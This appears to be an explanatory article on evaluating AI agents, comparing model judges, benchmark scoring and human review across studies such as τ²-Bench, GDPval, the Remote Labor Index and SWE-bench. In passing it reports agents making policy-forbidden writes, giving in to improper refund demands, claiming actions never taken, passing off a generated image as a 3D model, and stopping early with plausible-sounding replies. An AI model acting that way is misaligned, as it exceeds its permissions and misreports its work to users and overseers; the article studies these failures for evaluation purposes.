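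Model judges make some mistakes that human graders rarely would. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) reports that a judge sometimes starts doing the task instead of grading it, or describes something that isn't in the transcript. Evaluators can reduce these errors by clearly marking where the transcript begins and ends, and by requiring the judge to cite the passage behind each finding. Judges can also favour longer outputs, and outputs from themselves or similar models. An evaluator who switches to another judge model has to validate the whole setup again, because two models may apply the same rubric differently.

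Evaluators check a model judge by having people grade a sample of the same runs. Precision is the share of runs passed by the judge that people also passed, and recall is the share of runs passed by people that the judge also passed. A lenient judge tends to have high recall and low precision, and a strict one the reverse.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a person and a judge each grade 100 airline runs, and each passes 90 of them. They both pass 82 and both fail 2, so they agree on 84. That sounds good, but if each had picked 90 runs to pass at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

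$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each grader passes runs. Here $p_e = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so $\kappa = 0.02 / 0.18 \approx 0.11$. If each grader had passed 50 runs and they had still agreed on 84, $p_e$ would be 0.5 and kappa 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

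Cohen's kappa suits two graders who both put every run into a category. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale but also works with more graders, missing grades and ordered ratings, where a disagreement between 1 and 5 should count for more than one between 4 and 5. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory tests, 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system goes into use. The 0.67 threshold comes from Krippendorff's own guidance, and the other two are Caban's.

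Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance, so readers have no figure to compare with such a threshold. Caban chose the papers to cover a range of failings, so the share in the whole field may be lower.

### Four graders on the same runs

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested whether a judge can replace a benchmark's own scoring. Agents built on GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini attempted 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from *τ²-Bench*, three times under each of four arrangements of safeguards, for a total of 2,160 runs. Four graders scored every run. The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the required actions with stored answers. A model judge, also GPT-4.1 mini, reads the transcript and the tool calls. A second version of this judge also reads the company's policy. The fourth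 grader is a simple rule, applied without a model, that compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one.

The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. It was so consistent largely because it passed about 96% of all runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark's scoring failed, and failed only 17 of the runs that the scoring passed. A grader that passed every run would have agreed with the scoring 53.4% of the time, and the kappa between the judge and the scoring is only about 0.07.

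Disagreement alone doesn't show which grader is wrong, so Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the runs. They judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the records or leave them alone. They could see the policy, the transcript and the tool calls, but not the graders' verdicts or the benchmark's answers. They then met to settle their disagreements. The table shows how often each grader matched the final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 runs.

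| Grader | Request handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision on whether to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Model judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Model judge with the policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Write rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

On request handling and writes, the benchmark's scoring came closest to the human labels, and the judge did little better than a grader that always answers yes. Nearly all of the judge's errors favoured the agent. On whether the agent handled the request correctly, the judge wrongly passed about 40% of all runs and wrongly failed about 2%.

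No automatic grader beat a baseline that always answered "yes" on policy, but the two human graders also found this question hard. Their kappa was 0.69 on handling the request, 0.48 on the decision to write and only 0.32 on policy. They then met to clarify what counted as compliance and relabelled the policy question separately. Their raw agreement rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa slipped to 0.31 because both now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by lopsided labels, rose from 0.32 to 0.60. The policy labels are too uncertain to rank the automatic graders, and Im doesn't use them to do so.

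### Eleven forbidden writes

In 11 of the 120 runs, the agent made a change that the policy forbade. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. The software had shortened long transcripts before the judge saw them, but with the full text restored, the judge still passed 10 of the 11 without the policy and all 11 with it.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable reasoning model, did better, passing 6 of the 11 without the policy and none with it. But with the policy it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the people had labelled correct on all three questions. Im concludes that the policy made this judge stricter rather than more discerning. Part of the gap may come from different standards. The people counted a run as compliant if its final state was compliant, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake along the way, while the judge may have counted such mistakes against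 the run.

The write rule had to catch all 11, because it flags every write that the task didn't call for, and Im counts a run among the 11 if the agent made such a write and the people judged the decision to write wrong. The rest of the sample is a fairer test. Of the 53 runs in which the people judged the decision on writing wrong, the rule caught 24, the benchmark's scoring caught 40, and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34. In most of the runs the rule missed, the agent was supposed to change something but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time. The rule wrongly failed only 2 of the 55 fully correct runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed 11.

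Eleven cases are also too few for precise comparisons between judges. If GPT-5.6 Sol passes 6 of 11 forbidden writes, its true pass rate could plausibly be from about 23% to 83%. The stronger finding is the judge's leniency across the whole sample. All the agents and judges came from one company, and other models might err differently.

Im also tested safeguards in which a model reviews each write before it happens. Without them, agents made forbidden writes in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs, and the safeguards didn't reduce these rates significantly. Judging by the logs, one reason may be that the reviewing model didn't receive all the information it needed. In one retail run, it rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly on the ground that nothing confirmed the order's status. The status was at character 950 of the tool's output, but the software had passed on only the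 first 800 characters. Evaluators who get strange verdicts from a judge should therefore check what input it received.

### Strict rules and lenient judges on the web

The benchmark's scoring did well in Im's study partly because a correct database is easy to specify. Answers on the web can take many more forms. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 agent runs on five web benchmarks, and compared the labels with the benchmarks' fixed rules and with 12 model judges. When the rules passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time, but the rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. In one task, the agent must find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that names Acadia National Park in a full sentence fails, because the rule accepts only the name by itself.

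The judges missed fewer successes but passed many more failures. None reached a precision of 70%, so more than 30% of the runs each judge passed had failed. Often the judge simply accepted the agent's claims. In one run, the user wanted to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the basket but didn't buy it, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

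Such errors can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, the experts found that a GPT-4o agent succeeded at 42.3% of tasks and a Qwen2.5-VL agent at 33.3%. The fixed rules gave them 25.6% and 29.5%, and a GPT-4o judge gave them 50.0% and 52.6%, so both automatic graders ranked the weaker agent first. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer judges may be more precise. Still, the weaker judges in Im's study erred in the same direction, and so did the fixed scoring, which wrongly failed 11.2% of runs and wrongly passed 7.0%.

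### Faults that the reply doesn't reveal

A judge can also miss a fault because it is given too little of the run. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a customer-support test in which a scripted agent always acts correctly. Software then inserted one fault into each of 300 copies of the agent's runs, for example by skipping the eligibility check before a refund. The judges received these copies along with 100 clean runs.

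A judge given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 45% of the faults that left the refund or escalation correct, but it flagged the clean originals almost as often. Among runs with both versions available, the difference was 4.8 percentage points. If a fault doesn't change the reply, such a judge receives the same text with or without the fault and can't detect it. Mohammadi therefore recommends testing a judge on the clean version of every faulty run and reporting the difference between the two flag rates.

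The same model did far better when it was given every step and told to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. The instructions also mattered. When the judge was given every step but told to report only problems with the reply, it flagged 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had called the wrong tool.

Even the judge that checked every step rarely compared the reply with the records. In 50 runs, the software had added an invented promise to an otherwise correct reply. The judge caught all eight promises worded as an apology with a voucher, but only one of the 42 that used the other three wordings. One reply included a claim, found nowhere in the records, that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. The judge rated that run clean, with a stated confidence of 0.92.

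These figures come from one support desk and a small model, Qwen2.5 14B, and real faults are less clear-cut than inserted ones. Mohammadi had the same model act as the agent for 60 runs. Fixed checks found faults in 13 runs, and the step-by-step judge flagged only six of those. In most of the faulty runs it missed, the agent had stopped early with a reply that sounded like a solution.

### Choosing a grader

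Comparing the database with a stored final state works best when only one outcome is acceptable and the database captures it fully, as with a cancellation. Someone still has to check the answer key, since agents that had done the right thing were marked as failing because of errors in τ-bench's keys. The write rule detects less, but it costs almost nothing to run on every real conversation if the company can work out when a write is permissible. Im suggests specifying this for each type of request. A single rule per type is too coarse for an airline whose policy allows some cancellations and forbids others, but software could often decide from the booking date and the ticket class. Checking whether a customer's insurance covers her reason for cancelling is harder to automate.

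A model judge is the better choice when correct answers can take many forms, or when the fault lies in the steps the agent took or in what it said. The judge should see every step and be told to check each one, and the agent's reply probably needs a separate check against the records. People are better at judging questions of interpretation, provided they first agree on the criterion. Evaluators also need a sample of human labels to know how far to trust any judge.

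In the airline example, the customer bought her ticket thirteen days ago but says she booked it this morning. If the agent accepts her claim and cancels the booking, the state comparison and the write rule both mark the run as a failure, but a judge may well pass it because the conversation ends politely. If the agent tells her that it has cancelled the booking but never calls the tool, the database doesn't change, so the write rule counts the run as a correct refusal. Only a grader that compares the reply with the tool calls will detect the false statement. An airline that wants to catch both errors needs two graders, although Im didn't test a way of combining them.

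### Reading logs step by step

Log analysis uses the stored records of runs to check whether graders' verdicts, and the conclusions people draw from them, are sound. Dubois and colleagues let the evaluator start with a broad question and narrow it after exploring the logs. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first deciding which kind of validity the analysis is about, because that determines how much evidence is enough. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, and the main danger is overlooking some. To show that a certain behaviour makes success more likely, the evaluator has to limit both missed and wrongly identified cases of it.

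The evaluator next chooses which logs to read. A random sample shows how common a problem is, while a targeted sample helps the evaluator find problems sooner. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading runs that hit a token limit, successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, and runs by models that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. The evaluator also has to confirm that the logs contain the information needed to answer the question. For instance, an evaluator can't tell whether an agent cheated without seeing the instructions it received.

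The evaluator turns the findings from this first reading into a rubric, which a model can then apply to all the logs. Simple searches take less computation but often fail. Dubois and colleagues investigated why models scored unexpectedly low on a cybersecurity test and found that some had refused to do the work. Searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" failed because the models refused in too many different ways. They then had a model sort the logs into four categories, which separated persistent refusal from partial refusal and from quietly avoiding the task.

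People must then check a sample of the labels, ideally by labelling the same logs without seeing the model's labels. The sample should include logs in which the model found nothing, or its misses will go unnoticed.

Finally, the evaluator uses the checked labels to correct the score. If some tasks are broken, the evaluator drops or regrades them. If a judge is too lenient, the evaluator can subtract the share of runs it wrongly passed and add the share it wrongly failed. In Im's study, this turns the judge's pass rate of 96% into about 58%, close to the 57% from the human labels. The correction works because the error rates come from the same population of runs. They might not hold for another agent or another set of tasks.

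### The airline logs

Kirgis and colleagues followed these steps in their audit of the original τ-bench airline test, in which they found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. They wanted to know whether the scores understated what the agents could do. They looked for tasks that hardly any agent solved and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse, since a broken task would likely explain either pattern. They then gave two model judges the failed runs, the policy and the answer key. A judge could attribute a failure to the task only if the agent had followed the policy, had reasonably met the customer's request, and had most likely failed because of a defect in the task.

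The researchers then checked each task by hand. One of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had flagged 33 tasks, including 24 of the 25 flawed ones, for a recall of 96% and a precision of 73%. Such a judge is useful for narrowing the search, but an evaluator who relied on it alone would have thrown out nine sound tasks. Removing the flawed tasks roughly doubled the agents' average pass^5, the chance of succeeding in all five attempts.

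In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to press for something the policy forbids. A model judge searched the logs for runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the older GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. An airline choosing between them on pass^5 alone would have missed this difference, because pass^5 counts an improper refund the same as any other failure.

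### Objections to log analysis

Kirgis and colleagues argue that even a well-designed benchmark needs log analysis, because designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find, particularly on long tasks. One objection to log analysis is that only results matter, so an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. They reply that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depended on a quirk of the test may not happen again.

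The volume of the logs is a more practical difficulty. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines one run in which an agent had to write a machine-learning paper. The run generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work that the main agent had handed to helper agents. No one could read many runs of that length, and having a strong model read them repeatedly is expensive. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the judge has to read the full log only a few times while the evaluator refines the rubric, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than paying for extra runs. Their argument is persuasive for common problems such as a missing tool, but an evaluator looking for a rare and dangerous action may have to search every log.

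A model used to read logs also has the same faults as other model judges, so it has to be evaluated too. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent reader, because recognising a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. The evidence supports this for narrow questions. Mohammadi's judge detected every inserted case of a skipped eligibility check, while the judges in Im's study, which were asked a broader question, passed most of the forbidden writes. A rubric should therefore break a broad question such as "did the agent follow the policy?" into specific checks wherever it can.

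Analysts can also change the model, the rubric or the length of the passages until a pattern appears. Pilditch and colleagues designed their software, also named Transect, to make this easier to detect. It fixes the categories before the analysis, links each label to its source in the log and keeps the judges' individual answers. In the machine-learning run, a model labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and all five labels matched for about 82% of the outputs. Pilditch and colleagues point out that this agreement shows repeatability, not correctness. Im's judge was even more repeatable but was usually wrong about failed runs.

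A log may also contain only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it, and even a full account may not reflect how the model reached its decision. In the machine-learning run, the labelling model marked only 2 of the 580 outputs as forming hypotheses. The agent may have formed very few, but the labelling model may have missed some, or the agent may have formed them in reasoning that the log didn't record. Pilditch and colleagues say that their software can't distinguish these explanations, and suggest changing the setup and comparing further runs. Actions are easier to check, because tool calls normally appear in the log unless the agent has falsified the records.

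### Multiplying validity across layers

An evaluation can go wrong in its tasks, its simulated customers and its graders, and it is tempting to combine all three in one number. Caban proposes the bound

$$V_{\text{total}} \le V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3.$$

$V_1$ measures how well the tasks represent the intended ability, $V_2$ how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and $V_3$ how well the graders agree, using a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha. With values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the bound is 0.42. The formula assumes that the layers fail independently, and Caban presents it as a heuristic, not a theorem.

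The product cannot be calculated for many benchmarks. $V_3$ measures agreement, which requires at least two graders who could disagree, but τ-bench, OSWorld and SWE-bench each use a fixed rule that always gives the same verdict on the same result. This consistency does not justify setting $V_3$ to 1, because a rule can be consistently wrong. In Caban's example, a rule that looks for the word "Paris" always accepts the answer "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". WebArena uses a model judge for some tasks, but Caban found no published measurement of how well that judge agrees with people. Caban therefore does not calculate the product for any of the five benchmark configurations in the paper.

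Comparing a fixed rule with human labels, as Im did, would give a value for $V_3$, but the product would still be hard to interpret. Kappa depends on how many runs pass, so the same grader could get a different $V_3$ on easier tasks. The formula also assumes that flaws always add up, but a wrong answer key that lowers scores can partly offset a lenient judge that raises them.

Caban's own figures show how much the inputs depend on the choice of tasks. The $V_1$ of 0.62 for τ-bench comes from the airline tasks, 38% of which an agent passes by doing nothing. Caban applies it to the retail tasks because the $V_2$ figures come from them. Only 6% of retail tasks have a correct outcome that requires no change, so the same method would give a $V_1$ of about 0.94 there. Evaluators can avoid these problems by reporting each layer separately, which also shows them which part of the test to repair.

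## Measuring output quality

Even a grader that makes no mistakes may measure only part of what a user cares about. A pass/fail grade works well enough for cancelling an airline ticket, but poorly for a market report, a floor plan or a software patch, because an agent can finish any of these and still produce something that nobody would use. Evaluators have several ways to measure more of what makes an output useful, but the more complete measures usually take more human time.

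### Success, partial credit and rubrics

The task success rate is the share of runs that pass. It scores a report with one missing figure the same as an empty folder, and a barely adequate report the same as an excellent one. It also can't distinguish between agents when the work is too hard for all of them. On the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, most agents had a pass rate of 0.0%, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*.

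Partial credit gives an agent points for the parts of a task it completes. Across all tiers of the same test, GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of tasks in OpenAI's coding product Codex, with a mean score of 42.8%. In another scaffold, Ale Claw, it passed 23.0% but had a mean score of 45.8%. The gaps are small, but a buyer would choose a different scaffold depending on which measure they used.

The value of unfinished work depends on what is wrong with it. Someone can add a missing chart to a report in ten minutes, but a lawyer can't file a brief that cites an invented case, however good the rest is. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal assignments, therefore gives zero on its main measure to any submission with a material factual error, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI used the partial-credit measure when it announced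 that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam. A buyer can't tell from that lead how many more assignments Astra finished. The scores also cover different sets of tasks, 122 for Astra and 113 for Fable 5.2, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which Fable 5.2 had used a fallback model.

A rubric can also give points for qualities such as clarity or the use of evidence, which don't correspond to any one step of the task. The total score may then not show what changed. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) describes an experiment on 40 industrial maintenance scenarios in which researchers switched a model's extended reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the score for clarity rose from 61% to 92% and the rate of invented content fell from 12% to 5%, but the agent was no better at retrieving the right data or taking steps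 in the right order. An agent's average score could therefore rise while it kept fetching the wrong sensor readings.

Rubrics also miss whatever their writers didn't think to list. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Remote Labor Index*, a test of freelance work, they tried a detailed rubric for each project. They found that a deliverable could satisfy the listed items and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they switched to a single overall judgement with a written justification. Evaluators can then consider anything they notice, but developers have to work out what to fix from the written comments.

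### Blind comparison with an expert's work

Graders can assess an agent's work without a list of criteria if they have a professional's version to compare it with. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, uses this method for 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's own deliverable, which took an average of seven hours to produce. Another expert in the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published comparisons use a subset of 220.

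The usual headline figure is the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties. In the original paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6%. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models are hard to place on this scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement, has no GDPval score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a gain of 6.2 points over GPT-6 Astra, but on GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 1932 on its own variant, GDPval-AA, but that score is a rating relative to other models, not a share of tasks.

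GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% is the share of comparisons in which its work beat or tied with the experts' work. Because ties count in its favour, a score of 50% doesn't mark equality with a human. If a second professional did all the tasks, tied with the experts in half the comparisons and won half of the rest, that professional would score 75%.

Expert graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a verdict on a single deliverable is weak evidence. In the original study, OpenAI reduced this noise by sampling each model three times per task and giving each sample to three graders. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind. Some graders may have guessed which deliverable came from a machine, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

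Some of the defects that graders noticed were easy to fix. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, so the researchers added a general instruction to check its work and inspect the files as images. The agent then looked at its own output in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five points. Its earlier scores were low partly because of how OpenAI had set it up.

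A preference also doesn't show how serious a fault is. A memo that loses because of an ugly table counts the same as one that loses because of a wrong tax figure. A memo that wins may still be unusable if the expert's version was unusable too.

### Whether a client would accept it

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring whether work is usable in practice, because its evaluators judge whether a client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues bought samples of past work from freelancers, mostly on Upwork, and assembled 240 projects, each with a brief, input files and the professional's deliverable. The projects include product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. They took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

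An evaluator compares the agent's deliverable with the professional's on a three-point scale. The lowest rating means the work is worse than the professional's and a "reasonable client" would not accept it. The middle rating means the work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's and the client would accept it, and the highest means it is better than the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive one of the top two ratings. However, the evaluator has to imagine this client, and the scale has no clear place for work that is slightly worse than the professional's but good enough, such as a logo that someone who paid $20 might be happy with.

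Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators on its *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, with three evaluators voting on each deliverable. Chance alone would produce about the same agreement if each evaluator passed only 2.5% of projects.

When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The latest scores are from July 2026, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Better models probably explain much of this rise, but the Center had also improved the setup. A second agent now criticises each deliverable and the first revises it, a process that can repeat for up to 24 hours. The Center raised the budget from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens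 cost more.

Some failures are visible only to someone who opens the files. For one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to show GPT-5.5's 3D model, but it came from an image generator, and the actual model was crude and untextured. The Center's AI judge, which it had calibrated on earlier agents, gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate human evaluators gave it.

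### How one model can score 84.9% and 6.3%

Both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are supposed to measure economically valuable work, and GPT-5.5 took both tests within a few months.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Typical work in 44 mostly digital occupations | Past freelance projects in 23 categories |
| Common outputs | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs, data analysis |
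| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Judges | Experts in the occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts |
| A deliverable counts if | it beats or ties with the expert's | it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Both tests count matching a professional as success, so their standards differ less than their scores. The judges of the Remote Labor Index may be stricter, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 80 points. Project length doesn't seem to explain it either, since the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as human completion time rose. Agents still can't do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, while they finish some long coding jobs in minutes.

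The most likely explanation is the kind of work. Agents are good at producing text and tables, and much worse at operating the graphical software that a 3D model or an animation requires. The choice of tasks can also lower scores. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming because their web-based platform couldn't display it well, and programming is one of the things agents do best. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose only fields where they expect frontier AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and the best model scores 12%. They argue that a benchmark meant to track frontier models should not be built to mirror the whole economy.

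These percentages don't measure the share of the economy's work that AI can do. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the agent a complete brief, and neither includes work that requires talking to a client or colleague. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave the model less context, its results got worse. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean an agent could take over a whole job.

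### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

The maintainers of an open-source software project decide which patches to merge into the shared code. In March 2026, METR published a study comparing maintainers' decisions with the automatic scores on SWE-bench Verified.

Four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents. The patches addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems and came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written the patches. The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, much as they would any other, and either accepted it or requested changes and gave their main reason.

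All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included those 31 to check whether valid patches were failing the tests, and found that this had happened on only one of the 27 problems involved. It therefore counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject.

Reviewers are inconsistent too, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treated that figure as the ceiling and divided each agent's merge rate by it. For example, if the maintainers would merge 34% of an agent's patches, its adjusted merge rate is 34/68, or 50%.

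After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic scores (standard error 2.7). About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, but in others the patch broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting any test-passing patch that the maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, but scores were still about half as high as the automatic ones.

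The adjustment is less certain than the standard error suggests, because METR didn't include the uncertainty in the 68%. With 47 patches, the maintainers' true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be from 54% to 80%. An agent with a raw merge rate of 34% would then have an adjusted rate between 43% and 63%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the 68% too high and the agents look worse than they were. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many tests that reject correct repairs, so METR may have counted some good patches as failures. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, although real projects often require tests.

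METR found only weak evidence that the gap between automatic scores and merge rates is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write code that maintainers would merge. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises. All the patches came from one scaffold, and METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the complaints about style. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figures don't describe current models. The tasks were also small, with human patches changing about 17 lines on average.

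Nobody seems to have published a replication with the agents of late 2026. But developers have started to tell agents what maintainers want. When OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode, it told the model to follow the project's conventions, avoid unrelated changes and aim for "clean, mergeable code". Astra scored 53.3% on the main set, compared with 47.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives no score for Astra without these instructions, so their effect is unknown.

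### Research and office work

The gap between finishing a task and doing it acceptably can be wider when the task is less well defined. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. A test that only checked whether the experiments ran would have missed this. Two cases can't show how often it happens. Researchers may also judge an agent harshly when it answers their own question differently, but they are the people best placed to notice that an experiment doesn't support its conclusion.

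In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, the research group that published the results. None met the group's standard for an employee, although two of them lead its index of general capabilities. This is one employer's standard, and work that falls short of it may still save an employee time. But the result is recent and useful to weigh against the very high scores that the same models get elsewhere.

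User reports support this, though they are much weaker evidence. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra has been negative because the model often misjudges what the user wanted, even though it solves very hard problems. Benchmarks with complete, precise instructions would rarely expose that fault.

### The cost of an accepted result

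An agent that fails often may still be worth using if its attempts are cheap and failures are easy to spot. Patwardhan and colleagues modelled an expert who asks a model for a deliverable, reviews it, tries again if it isn't good enough, and eventually does the work personally if no attempt succeeds. For a single attempt, let $H$ be the cost of the expert doing the task alone, $m$ the cost of running the model, $r$ the cost of reviewing its work, and $p$ the chance that the expert accepts it. The expected cost is

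$$E = m + r + (1-p)H,$$

which is less than $H$ whenever $p > (m+r)/H$. If the task takes seven hours, a review takes one hour and the model costs almost nothing, the expert saves time on average as long as more than one attempt in seven is acceptable. Further attempts help by the same rule, provided each has the same chance of success. In practice, a model that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again.

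This calculation assumes that the expert notices every serious fault. If a reviewer lets through harmful work with probability $q$, and each such error costs $D$, the expected cost rises by $qD$. Suppose a task costs $700 to do by hand, a review costs $100, and the reviewer accepts 80% of the model's attempts. Ignoring the price of the model, the expected cost is $240. If one attempt in twenty contains a missed error that costs $20,000 to fix, the expected cost rises to $1,240, which is more than the cost of doing the task by hand.

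Published cost figures usually leave out the cost of reviewing an agent's work and the cost of its errors. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, which is the cost of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Such comparisons also depend on how much reasoning each model is allowed to do. OpenAI put the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of Claude Fable 5.2's, but it compared Astra's "xhigh" setting with Fable's maximum. thezvi thinks there was no good reason to run Fable at its maximum.

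On the Remote Labor Index, only 15.8% of Fable 5's projects were acceptable, so each accepted project would have cost about $950 in computing if the model had used its full $150 budget on every project. The corresponding maximums are $600 for Opus 4.8 and $800 for GPT-5.5, compared with an average of $633 for the human professionals. Actual spending was lower because the Center for AI Safety set the budgets so that most projects would stay below them. But these figures don't include the time needed to find the good deliverables among the bad ones.

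Mazeika and colleagues have a measure of savings, which they call autoflation:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \min\left(\text{cost}(H),\ \min_j \text{cost}(AI_j)\right)}{\sum \text{cost}(H)}.$$

For each project, the measure takes the cost of the cheapest successful method, either the human professional or one of the AI agents $j$. An agent that fails is assigned an infinite cost, so the formula uses the human price when no agent succeeds and leaves out the money spent on failed attempts. The measure therefore shows what a client could save by knowing in advance which projects an agent would complete, and few clients know that.

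### Whether people finish sooner

An agent can produce acceptable work without saving anyone time, because people have to write prompts, wait for results, read them and repair them. METR measured the overall effect on working time in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI tools. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. Before the trial they had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

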